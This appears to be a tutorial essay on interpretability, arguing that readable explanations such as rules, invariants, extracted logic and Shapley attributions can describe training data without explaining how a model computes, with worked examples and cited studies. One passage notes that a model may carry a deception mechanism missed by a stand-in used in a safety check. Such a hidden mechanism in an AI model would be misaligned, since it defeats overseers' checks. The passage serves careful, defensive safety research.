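# Why a readable abstraction can describe the data without explaining the model

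## Two things an explanation can be about

Interpretability research tries to find out what trained machine-learning models have learned and why they give the answers they give. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to study the finished network, and they usually report something short enough to read, such as a rule, a ranking of input features, a labelled direction among the network's internal numbers, or a sentence in English.

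A method meant to describe a network may instead describe patterns in the dataset the network learned from. The resulting description can be true of the data without explaining the network.

A *predictor* is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a text, and returns an answer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers usually get one. A training procedure searches a large family of functions for one whose average error on the training examples is small, and the engineers then check it on held-out examples from the same source. Both steps compare the function's answers with correct labels, without examining how the function arrives at those answers.

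In a neural network, the function is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is an *activation*. An *abstraction* is a simplified description that groups many inputs together. For example, "If X went to Y, X is at Y" covers both Mary in the kitchen and John in the garden. Unification Networks, a neural-symbolic system from 2019, learn this kind of abstraction, with variables in it, from short stories.

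An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see whether the output changes. In a simple example from *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave language models a passage and a yes-or-no question, deleted one sentence of the prompt, and measured how much the log-odds of the answer (the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no") changed. The size of the change is the sentence's causal effect on the answer. As they note, this effect is not a complete account of the mechanism.

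### Data claims and model claims

A *data claim* is a statement whose truth depends only on the inputs and labels, such as "in these records, everyone with a cough has the infection". Training a model on the records doesn't change whether it is true. A *model claim* is a statement about what a particular predictor computes or relies on, such as "this network's diagnosis depends on the cough". The dataset is enough to check a data claim, but checking a model claim requires the predictor.

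Claims about the data should be kept separate from claims about the model, because whether a data claim is true depends only on the inputs and labels. Two predictors can label all of those inputs correctly and still differ inside. The data claim is equally true for both, so it is not enough on its own to identify which predictor one has.

Data claims are useful in their own right, and someone who wants to learn about infections rather than the network may need nothing else. But a data claim is misleading when it is presented as an explanation of how the model works.

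### An example with two features

Suppose a dataset has two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. In the data, x1 always equals x2, and the label is x1. Predictor A returns x1, predictor B returns x2, and predictor C returns their mean.

| Input (x1, x2) | In the data? | Label | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | none | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
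| (0, 1) | no | none | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rule "the label equals x1" is true of the data whichever predictor we use. As an explanation of the predictors, it is right for A, wrong for B and half right for C, but the first two rows cannot show which case applies. Changing (1, 1) to (1, 0), an intervention on x2 with x1 held fixed, does show it, because A still returns 1 while B drops to 0 and C to 0.5.

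D'Amour and colleagues compare this sort of situation to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, and here the comparison is exact. Any predictor of the form w1·x1 + w2·x2 fits the data perfectly as long as w1 + w2 = 1. This single equation in two unknowns has infinitely many solutions, including A, B and C. Adding a million more copies of (1, 1) only repeats the same equation. The output on (1, 0) is w1, so observing it gives the second equation needed to determine both weights.

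This works so neatly only because we assume the predictor is a weighted sum. Suppose a fourth predictor returns the product of x1 and x2. It also fits the data, and on (1, 0) it returns 0, as B does. Only the input (0, 1) separates them, because B returns 1 and the product is 0. An intervention rules out accounts that are inconsistent with its result, but it doesn't prove that any particular remaining account is correct.

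In practice, models trained on the same data can score alike on the standard test and very differently on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But when subject and object were swapped, so that the correct answer was, for example, that "the lawyer visited the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer", accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Because all the copies had the same training data, no rule about that data could have predicted which copy would get which score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many predictors with equally good held-out scores, and they found signs of this in vision,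 medical imaging, language and health-record systems.

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models of different sizes and from different makers. For each pair of models, they correlated the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and then correlated the effects of deleting each sentence. The median squared correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) was .718 for the answers and .451 for the effects. Part of this gap arises because a shared yes or no inflates the first figure. The gap narrows among questions with the same true answer and can reverse where both models are right. Agreement on answers is still poor evidence of agreement on the effects of deletions, though the results don't show that models always agree more on answers.

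Collecting more data sometimes makes the wrong predictors fail. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss a 2021 study of networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks' output depended partly on the laterality marker, the small label that shows which side of the body is which. Researchers established this by intervening on the images. When they swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the output shifted much further than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and at new hospitals, where that coincidence no longer held, the networks lost about half their performance.

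Their second case is harder. Suppose that in every hospital anyone can sample, sick patients lie on the table in one position and healthy patients in another. A network that responds to posture and a network that responds to the lungs then give identical predictions on every available image, so their validation results are identical too. Sampling more hospitals of the same kind would not distinguish them. A single sick patient in the healthy position, the input (1, 0) in the table above, would do so. By assumption no such patient turns up, so someone has to produce the case deliberately, by editing an image or finding a ward that puts every patient in the same position.

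Oh and Jin criticize the opposite inference, from a correct account of the model to a conclusion about the disease. That inference also fails without outside knowledge of the disease, because a model can match a phenomenon's outcomes without working the way the phenomenon does.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *faithfulness* from *plausibility*, the terms that most of the later literature uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. "It returns x1" is faithful to predictor A but not to B. It is equally plausible for both because the rule holds in the data.

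An explanation can help its users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show this. The system highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons, but it picks random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more sensible, trust those answers more, and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because a person able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

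*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects less artificial examples. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotion in a dead salmon. Similarly, several explanation methods for machine learning produce plausible results when run on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Saliency maps, for instance, shade the parts of an image that most influence the output. They can still look reasonable after researchers randomise the weights, even though their appearance then cannot reflect anything the network learned.

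Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

*Fidelity* is easier to measure. When an explanation can produce outputs itself, as a short rule or a small decision tree can, its fidelity is how often its output matches the model's on a given set of inputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes comparing outputs as a common strategy. The result depends on which inputs are used. For example, the rule "return x1" has 100% fidelity to predictor B on the data, but only 50% over all four possible inputs, counted equally.

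*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measures the disagreement between a stand-in g and a model f as the average of (g(x) − f(x))² over inputs drawn from a distribution μ, so the result depends on the choice of inputs. With "return x1" as g, the disagreement on the data is 0 for A, B and C. Over the four inputs, it is 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.125 for C. Burger also fitted simple stand-ins to a small neural network around 50 chosen inputs. The mean disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but about twice as high (0.1094) close to the input each stand-in was supposed to explain.

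A better stand-in would help only partly. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that no single explanation simpler than the model stays faithful under every distribution of inputs, because the distribution can always be shifted towards some rare region where the explanation is wrong. In the example, mixing a share p of inputs like (1, 0) into the data raises the disagreement between "return x1" and B from 0 to p.

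Even if two predictors' outputs match on every possible input, the steps that produce them can differ. Predictor A, for example, could instead compute the mean m = (x1 + x2)/2 and the half-difference d = (x1 − x2)/2, then return m + d. The sum is always x1, so no test on inputs and outputs can distinguish this version from the plain one. Yet its intermediate numbers depend on x2, and setting d to zero on the input (1, 0) lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. The plain version has no d to change. Agreement in the steps of the computation, as well as in the outputs, is called *mechanistic faithfulness*. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction between "behavioural" and "explanatory" faithfulness.

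Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations depend on what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two versions of A are a counterexample. Access to the internals helps but does not guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that, in experiments on small networks, many different subnetworks each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and any one of them had several valid interpretations. More formal intervention tests are meant to narrow the choice.

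High fidelity does not make a stand-in a good description of the data either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. This stand-in captured 92% of the variation in the network's output but 67% of the variation in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear model fitted directly to those costs. Someone who wanted to understand insurance costs would have done better to use the ordinary linear model than the network and its stand-in.

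### What depends on the difference

The most direct consequence is wrong predictions on new inputs. Anyone who takes "the label equals x1" as an explanation of predictor B will expect it to return 1 on the input (1, 0), but it returns 0. If the source of x2 later fails and sends only zeros, A will work as before, but B will return 0 for every input.

Debugging is similar. If a team inspects its X-ray collection and finds that the markers correlate with the diagnosis, it has learned that the network could have used them as a shortcut. The marker swap shows whether the network did. Without that test, the team may spend its time removing a marker that never affected the output and leave in place the feature that did.

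The distinction also matters to people subject to a model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg take the case of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here. Suppose x1 is a prior conviction and x2 a neighbourhood, and the two always coincide in the records. A defendant judged by predictor B would be told about the conviction and contest that, with no reason to object to the use of the neighbourhood. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) gives some idea of how far stated grounds and actual decisions can diverge in lending. It tested explanations from LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a predictor's answers near one input, by using them as rules. The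 rate of false positives, where applicants met the stated grounds for a decision but the model decided otherwise, was 19.78% on one credit dataset and 15.71% on another. The other methods compared had a rate of zero.

In a safety check, the mistake can be falsely reassuring. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who study a readable stand-in for a model, find no mechanism for deception in it, and declare the model safe. The researchers have established only that they found no such mechanism in the stand-in, and the model may produce the same outputs in a different way. The survey recommends wording the finding as narrowly as the search. For example, researchers could report that "no deception circuit was found" among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, not that none exists.

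## Unification Networks: readable rules, unread predictor

Unification Networks put a readable rule inside the network, on the path from the question to the answer. In *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification*, Cingillioglu and Russo (2019) asked whether a network can learn from examples alone which symbols in a story or sequence can vary. In logic programming, a programmer supplies these variables. The paper, revised in 2020, contains an unusual warning that people should not take its rules for explanations of the network.

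The rules are called *invariants*. One of them, learned from short stories about animals, is roughly that if X and Z are the same kind of animal and Z is a certain colour, then X is that colour too. It covers every training and test example of its task.

### From an example to an answer

The system works in five steps.

1. Pick an example G from the training data to serve as a template. In a small illustration, G is "7 4", and the task is to return the head, meaning the first symbol of a sequence.
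2. Give each symbol in G a *variableness* ψ, a learned number between 0 and 1. At 1 the symbol is a full variable, and at 0 it is a constant.
3. Compute two lists of numbers for each symbol in G and in the new example K. The *features* represent the symbol itself, such as a particular frog called Bernhard. The *unifying features* serve only for matching and might represent the notion of "someone".
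4. Match the symbols. Each symbol in G gets a set of attention weights over the symbols in K, which add up to 1 and are larger where the unifying features align better. Let E be the average of K's features under these weights, and A the template symbol's own features. The blend is U = ψE + (1 − ψ)A.
5. Pass U to a separate network f, the predictor, which returns the answer.

In logic, unification means finding values for variables that make two expressions the same. Steps 2 to 4 are *soft* unification because they use weights instead of outright substitutions. Suppose training has made 7 a full variable and left 4 constant, which Cingillioglu and Russo write as "V:7 4". The steps then give the following for the new sequence "3 9", using idealised values.

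| Template symbol | ψ | Match in "3 9" | What f receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

So f receives "3 4", without the 9, and can return 3, the head of the new sequence. The predictor can be any kind of network. It is a small fully connected network for sequences, a convolutional one for grids and, for stories, a *memory network*, which picks out relevant sentences over several rounds.

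Training adjusts the parts to reduce this loss:

J = λ_K · L(f(K), a) + λ_I · [L(f(U), a) + τ · Σψ]

Here a is the correct answer, and L is the negative logarithm of the probability that f assigns to it. The first term measures L on the raw question, the second measures it on the blend, and the third sums ψ over the symbols, with τ = 0.1 in the first version of the paper. For sequences and grids, λ_K is zero, so f trains only on blends. For the memory networks, f trains on raw questions for 40 passes through the data before unification starts. An extra term then pulls f's internal states on the template towards its states on the question.

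Without the third term, the system can set ψ to 1 everywhere and match every position in G to the corresponding position in K, so that U equals K. Cingillioglu and Russo call this the trivial solution in their slides for *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification*, because everything is a variable and nothing of the template remains. With τ at 0.1, a full variable adds 0.1 to the loss. It offsets this penalty only if it improves predictions by about as much as raising the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 1.

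The penalty applies only to ψ, though. Lowering ψ from 1 to 0.04 cuts the penalty by 96% and, in principle, loses no information. The template's features A are the same for every question, so f can subtract 0.96·A from the blend and multiply the remainder by 25 to recover E exactly. The sequence and grid models were trained without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, which would have discouraged this. A small ψ is therefore poor evidence that a symbol is nearly constant.

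### What the networks learned

The revised paper uses five datasets. Two consist of artificial puzzles. In one, the task is to return a constant, or the head, tail or repeated symbol of a four-symbol sequence. In the other, the task is to find a feature of a 3×3 grid, such as the centre of a cross. The third dataset is bAbI, a standard collection of 20 kinds of short synthetic story with questions. The fourth contains 12 kinds of small logic program, each with a statement that does or does not follow from it. The fifth, for sentiment analysis, is the only one with real-world text.

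Unification helped most on the puzzles. It raised accuracy on unseen sequences and grids by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 when each task had at most 50 training examples. It did not lower accuracy on sentiment. The results on bAbI depended on whether the training data also marked which sentences in a story were relevant (strong supervision) or gave only the answer (weak supervision). The figures for Unification Networks come from the best of three runs on each task.

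| System, 1,000 training examples per task | Supervision | Mean error | Tasks with error above 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unification Memory Network | strong | 5.1% | 3 of 20 |
| Memory Network (MemNN) | strong | 6.7% | 4 of 20 |
| Unification Memory Network | weak | 18.8% | 10 of 20 |
| End-to-end memory network (N2N) | weak | 13.9% | 11 of 20 |
| Gated version of N2N | weak | 12.7% | 10 of 20 |
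| Query-reduction network (QRN) | weak | 11.3% | 5 of 20 |
| Recurrent entity network (EntNet) | weak | 29.6% | 15 of 20 |

The system did slightly better than the most similar model with strong supervision, but worse than three of the four alternatives with weak supervision. On stories that need two supporting facts, its error was 0.1% with strong supervision and 62.3% with weak supervision. Cingillioglu and Russo think the model tries to unify arbitrary sentences when none are marked. On the logic programs, its mean error with strong supervision was 27.4%, compared with 31.5% for an earlier model of theirs.

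The researchers generated the puzzles and logic programs themselves, so they knew the correct invariants and could count exact matches. For sequences, 18 of 20 learned invariants matched. Depending on the training configuration, 13 or 14 of 20 matched for grids, and 7 or 23 of 36 for logic.

A reviewer of the NeurIPS version of *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification* (2020) had asked for a measurement of this sort, to find out whether the network was using the proposed idea or whether something else produced the improvement. The count does not settle that, because it compares the rule with the process that generated the data. A network could have the expected rule and a predictor that uses it oddly, or it could have an unexpected rule and still answer well, which happened repeatedly.

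### Where the rule and its use come apart

In one bAbI story, Bill went to the school this morning and to the park yesterday, and the question is where he was before the school. The learned invariant marks "morning" as a variable, along with Bill and the places, which is sensible because the answer depends on when things happened. But the task requires putting times in order, and the invariant contains nothing about that. The error on this task was only 0.1% under strong supervision, but how the predictor f places yesterday before this morning is hidden in its weights.

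The yes-or-no stories have the same gap. Their invariant has one variable for the person and one for the place, and its rule is that if someone went back to a place and the question is whether that person is there, the answer is yes. The same network also has to answer "no" when the two places differ, so f does the comparison, which is the whole task. An earlier run on this task produced a different invariant, whose only variable, "bathroom", attended to both the person and the place in the new story. Cingillioglu and Russo attribute this to the penalty on ψ, which is smaller when one variable stands for two things. A reader comparing the two invariants would wrongly conclude that the person matters in only one of the networks.

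Before the penalty was added, the models had the opposite problem. They marked too many symbols as variables and bound several of them to the same value, which turned one sentence into "bathroom bathroom to the bathroom". The predictor f still correctly answered "bathroom", even though the sentence no longer described a person going somewhere, so f can't have needed one that did.

In the sequence puzzles, f and the matching step can produce the right answer even when the rule is misleading. The invariant "V:8 5 2 2" has its variable at the head, yet it can be used to return the *tail*. Suppose the new sequence is "1 6 3 7". If the unifying features match the template's 8 to the last symbol, f receives "7 5 2 2" and only has to copy the first position to return 7, the right answer. Someone reading the rule would expect the first symbol of the input to matter, but the last one does. The network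 that computes the unifying features, which is as unread as f, runs over the whole sequence and, in the revised version, also receives the task label, so it can find the tail by itself.

The printed rule also omits information that the predictor f uses. In one logic task, a template with two arguments has to match a statement with only one, and both of its variables bind to the same constant, q. The template then looks the same for p(q) and p(q, q), yet f learns to distinguish them. Cingillioglu and Russo guess that f uses the difference between the variables' small ψ values, 0.037 and 0.042. That guess is incomplete at best, because ψ is fixed after training and so has the same values for both statements. Something else, perhaps a little attention on the comma or a bracket, would also have to differ.

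The printed rule also depends on a threshold. In the first version of the paper, a symbol counted as a variable if ψ was above 0.1 on bAbI and above 0 elsewhere. With the bAbI threshold, the two symbols with values of 0.037 and 0.042 would have printed as constants. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that a symbol with a ψ of around 0.03 should count as a variable. It may well be one, since f can amplify a weak signal, but we can't tell from the size of ψ alone. An experimenter would have to change what the symbol binds to and see whether the answer changes.

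Cingillioglu and Russo write that although the rules may seem to make the network more interpretable, "this transparency is not of the model f but of the data". The invariant approximates the pattern behind the examples, but how f uses it remains unknown. They contrast this with an earlier claim that memory networks discover patterns such as "X dropped Y", which was based only on the networks' correct answers to new questions. Unification Networks at least make the pattern explicit, and f's answer depends on it.

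### What the rule's place in the network guarantees

Their conclusion is right about f's reasoning, but it understates the rule's role. An invariant affects the network's answers because it determines f's input, whereas a rule mined from the dataset by a separate program would have no effect on them.

In the ideal case, every ψ is exactly 0 or 1 and every match is to a single symbol. At a constant position, f then receives the same input for every question, so its input can change only through the variables. With "V:7 4", f receives "3 4" for both "3 9" and "3 5", so it must return the same answer. This is a claim about the model, and it follows from the architecture without any experiment.

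The invariant doesn't determine how f computes its answer. For instance, f could copy the first position, or it could treat the symbols as numbers, add the two positions and subtract 4. Both methods give 3 on "3 4", and they agree on every input f can receive because the second position is always 4. Their outputs differ only if someone intervenes to change the second position, for example to 5, which makes the second method return 4. Some of the mismatched invariants also have extra variables that the correct answer does not require, so marking a position as a variable shows only that information could reach f through it, and f may not have used that information.

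The guarantee is also weaker in the trained system than in the ideal case. The sigmoid that produces ψ from a learned weight never reaches 0, so a little of the new example enters at every position. The attention weights depend on all of K, including symbols that never appear in the blend. In the memory networks, f also processes the raw question to choose which sentences to unify.

Research on *rationalization* shows that the choice of what to select can itself convey the label. One network selects a few words of a text, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers value the method because unselected words are guaranteed to contribute nothing to the second network's input. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task was to judge whether a beer review was positive about the beer's appearance, and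 the selected "reason" was a full stop. If the selector includes a full stop for positive reviews and omits it for negative ones, the second network can predict the label from that alone. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes the same failure with sentence position, where the selector eventually chose the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other. The second network still received only the selected text, but the selector had based its choice on the whole text. An attention step trained jointly with f could encode the label in its selection in the same way.

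The mismatched invariants also complicate the other half of the paper's conclusion, that the transparency applies to the data. "V:8 5 2 2" describes the tail task poorly, because the last symbol is the one that matters there. At most, it describes an arrangement that one trained copy happened to reach, in which the first position carries the answer. An invariant describes the data well when it matches the expected rule, and on the logic programs at least 13 of 36 did not match.

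### Freezing the predictor

Much of this trouble arises because f and the matching step train together and can adapt to each other. Cingillioglu and Russo observed that training f first, as they did for the memory networks, seemed to produce more robust and consistent invariants. They suspect that a pre-trained f pushes the blend to resemble a real question. But in the memory networks, f keeps training after unification starts. Freezing f at that point would constrain the matching step more, because it would then have to supply inputs that f can already handle.

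Freezing f after it has trained on ordinary sequences would rule out some of the cases above. Suppose f has learned to return the last symbol, and the matching step then gives it "7 5 2 2". A frozen f returns 2, which is wrong, so training has to find another invariant. Freezing should also make ψ easier to interpret, provided the symbols' features are frozen too. A predictor trained only on pure symbols would treat a blend that is 96% the old symbol as the old symbol, so a working variable would need a large ψ.

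Liu and colleagues found support for this idea in a different kind of system. They trained a predictor on beer reviews, showing it only a random 10% of the words. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training examples by picking up accidental patterns, which did not carry over well to new reviews. A predictor trained on full texts was about 58% accurate on the same snippets, not far above chance for a two-way choice. A predictor that has learned its task on ordinary inputs is much less able to exploit meaningless ones.

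Pre-training without freezing was not enough. All the logic models were trained this way, and they produced the lowest share of exact matches, although their task was also harder. Even a frozen f may answer "bathroom" to "bathroom bathroom to the bathroom", or use some shortcut to order the times in the Bill story. Freezing makes the invariant more likely to be a pattern f can already use, but it does not make f easier to read.

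### Letting the rule compute the answer

A more thorough remedy is to remove the separate predictor and have the rule produce the answer. *pix2rule* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2021) moved toward this with a layer whose weights act as logical rules. The resulting neural DNF models have a layer of soft "and" units followed by a layer of soft "or" units (DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "ands"). After training, a program translates the weights into ordinary logic. If the translation is exact, the resulting rule is the computation that produces the model's answer.

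The translation from weights to a logical rule often isn't exact. In *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025) work through an "and" unit with five inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and the weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and subtracts 12, and it counts as true if the result is above zero. When only the fourth input is true, the sum is 18 and the result is 6. If one of the three inputs with small weights changes, the result is 2, so the unit is still true, but if two change, the result is −2 and the unit is false. The unit therefore requires the first and fifth inputs to be false and at least two of the three weaker conditions to hold.

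The standard translation drops weights below a threshold and treats the rest as equal. If it keeps all five, the rule requires all five conditions, which covers only one of the four input patterns that make the unit true. If it drops the three small weights, the rule is true for eight patterns, four of them wrongly. Baugh and colleagues instead split the unit into three rules, each omitting one of the weaker conditions, and together these reproduce the unit exactly on true-or-false inputs. On a mushroom dataset, the old translation lowered F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.316, while the new one lowered it by 0.029. The loss shrank on nine of the ten datasets, but the method's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit.

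Splitting doesn't work for the "or" layer, where the problem with small ψ values returns. In one of the paper's examples, two "and" units output −0.52 and 0.54, which translate to false and true. An "or" unit outputs true when given the raw numbers, but false when given −1 and 1 instead. This happens because the unit's output depends on the size of the numbers, and the printed rule keeps only their sign.

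This also happens in concept-based models, which predict named concepts and then use them to predict a label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how the concept values come to hold extra information that helps predict the label, so the model no longer relies only on the concepts a person reads. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of this *leakage* as a concept's learned representation carrying more information about the label than the true concept does. It also notes that restricting the label predictor to the concepts can substantially lower accuracy, so designers have a reason to tolerate some leakage.

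A direct check is to run the extracted rules without the network. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a system that learns formulas over symbols recognised in images, did well on this check in a test on 3×3 boards of handwritten digits. The paper reports that one rival model failed once its weights were rounded to true-or-false values, and that two others gave less accurate rules.

*What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026) avoids the translation problem by putting the finished rules back into the network. Its system, RULES, predicts the next event in a sequence, such as a customer's next purchase. A rule might be that someone who bought a computer case 1 to 43 days ago and a processor 2 to 21 days ago will probably buy a motherboard or a power supply next. Each rule is either active or not, and an active rule adds a fixed list of scores, one for each possible next event.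 The prediction comes from the sum of these lists and a constant. One can therefore calculate in advance how removing a rule will change the prediction, which nobody could do for an invariant and f.

Rules alone are often not accurate enough, so Bauerschmidt and colleagues also built RUNES, which freezes the rules and trains an ordinary transformer, the *residual network*, to add corrections to the rules' scores. This is the reverse of freezing f, since the readable rules stay fixed so that the unreadable transformer cannot absorb them.

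| Dataset | Number of rules | Accuracy, rules alone | Accuracy, rules and residual | Accuracy, transformer alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holidays | 26 | 97.57% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Chorales | 33 | 21.00% | 37.00% | 39.35% |
| Commits | 51 | 19.60% | 18.31% | 20.10% |
| Rolling Mill | 77 | 34.13% | 70.44% | 71.24% |
| Amazon | 42 | 6.53% | 17.55% | 17.61% |

The rules supply nearly all of the accuracy on Holidays, but on Amazon purchases most of it comes from the residual network, so for those predictions the user still relies on an unread predictor. At least one rule is active in 64% of test predictions on average across the four datasets where the residual network helps, but in only 17% on Amazon. When a rule is active, the residual network corrects a wrong answer in 17% of cases and makes a right one wrong in 3%. An active rule therefore doesn't show that the rules alone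 would have given the same answer, but a user can check this for each prediction because the rule and network scores are added together.

RULES starts from events that already have names, as Unification Networks start from words and digits. Systems that take images must first use a neural network to produce their symbols. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that an explanation based on the rules is then faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't explain how the network arrived at the symbols. Their example is a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, because both lead to stopping. Every decision is correct until the system is installed in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people.

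*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls such cases *reasoning shortcuts* and attributes them to the training data, because in many tasks the correct answers do not contain enough information to determine what the symbols should mean. Marra and colleagues give an extreme case in which a network must read three images of digits, and the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0. The rule 0 + 0 = 0 then accurately describes what the system computes but is useless as a description of the images. Labelling some of the symbols directly would exclude that solution, but this requires the detailed supervision that many of these systems are meant to avoid.

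## Feature importance for a feature the model never reads

Invariants and logical rules are part of the systems that use them, but many other explanation methods describe a finished predictor from the outside. The most common kind is *feature attribution*, which uses a number to show how much each input feature contributed to one prediction, such as how much an applicant's income and debts each contributed to a predicted risk of default.

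People often calculate these shares with the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. One of the two common ways to apply it to a predictor can assign importance to a feature that the model does not receive.

### Dividing the credit

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shapley values with a company whose profit depends on who comes to work. Suppose Ann alone would earn 60, Bo alone would earn 20, and together they earn 100. If Ann arrives first, she adds 60 and Bo adds 40. If Bo arrives first, he adds 20 and Ann adds 80. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add across all orders of arrival, so Ann gets 70 and Bo gets 30.

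For n players, with v(S) standing for what a group S earns, the Shapley value of player i is:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is the amount i adds to the earnings by joining S. This is the only division that satisfies a short list of conditions, one of which is that a player who never changes the earnings gets nothing.

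For a predictor f, the features are the players and the prediction is the earnings. Unlike a company, which can open without Bo, a model that expects two numbers cannot run on one, so calculating v(S) requires some way of filling in the features outside S.

- *Observational*: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The unknown features take values from cases that match this one on the known features. If we know that someone weighs 120 kg, we fill in the waist measurements of people who weigh 120 kg.
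- *Interventional*: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The unknown features take values from the whole dataset, whatever the known ones are. The person who weighs 120 kg may get anyone's waist measurement, which breaks the dependence between the two features.

These are also called conditional and marginal, or on-manifold and off-manifold. The *data manifold* is the region of inputs that can realistically occur.

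### The same model with two sets of values

The model f(x) = x1 has two input features, x1 and x2, but uses only x1. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. We want to explain the model's output for the input (1, 1).

| Known features | v, observational | v, interventional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.8 | 0 |
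| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x2 alone is known. Among cases with x2 = 1, the average of x1 is 0.8, but over the whole dataset it is 0.

In the interventional version, x1 adds 1 whether it comes before or after x2, so the values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. In the observational version, x2 adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.4. x1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, which averages to 0.6.

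The observational values can change while the model stays the same. If the correlation were 0.2, they would be 0.9 for x1 and 0.1 for x2. If the features always coincided, they would be 0.5 each, and a model that returned x2 instead would get the same values. So the 0.4 shows that knowing x2 helps predict the model's output, but it is not evidence that the model uses x2. The interventional values depend much less on the data. For a linear model they are β_i(x_i − μ_i), the feature's weight times its difference from its average, so correlations between features do not affect them.

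SHAP, a widely used method and software package for Shapley values, started from the observational definition. Conditional averages are hard to estimate, because few people in a dataset will match on several measurements at once. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, therefore suggested an approximation that ignores the dependence between known and unknown features. This approximation produces the interventional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that it was the right definition all along. They reasoned that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations between the things those inputs describe. To measure how much an input matters, one should therefore change the number that goes into the program, not the person it describes, and leave the other inputs distributed as usual.

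Under Shapley's conditions, a player who never changes the earnings gets no credit. Janzing and colleagues explain that this condition applies to v rather than f. In the table, learning x2 raises the observational v from 0 to 0.8, so the condition doesn't rule out credit for x2, even though f ignores it.

### Body mass index, loans and genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared the two versions on linear models in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* One model predicted whether people would die within five years, based on health-survey records of 25,535 individuals. Its inputs were age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The researchers left out body mass index (BMI) but still calculated its importance. The interventional value was zero, while the observational value was nonzero because BMI correlates with features the model uses.

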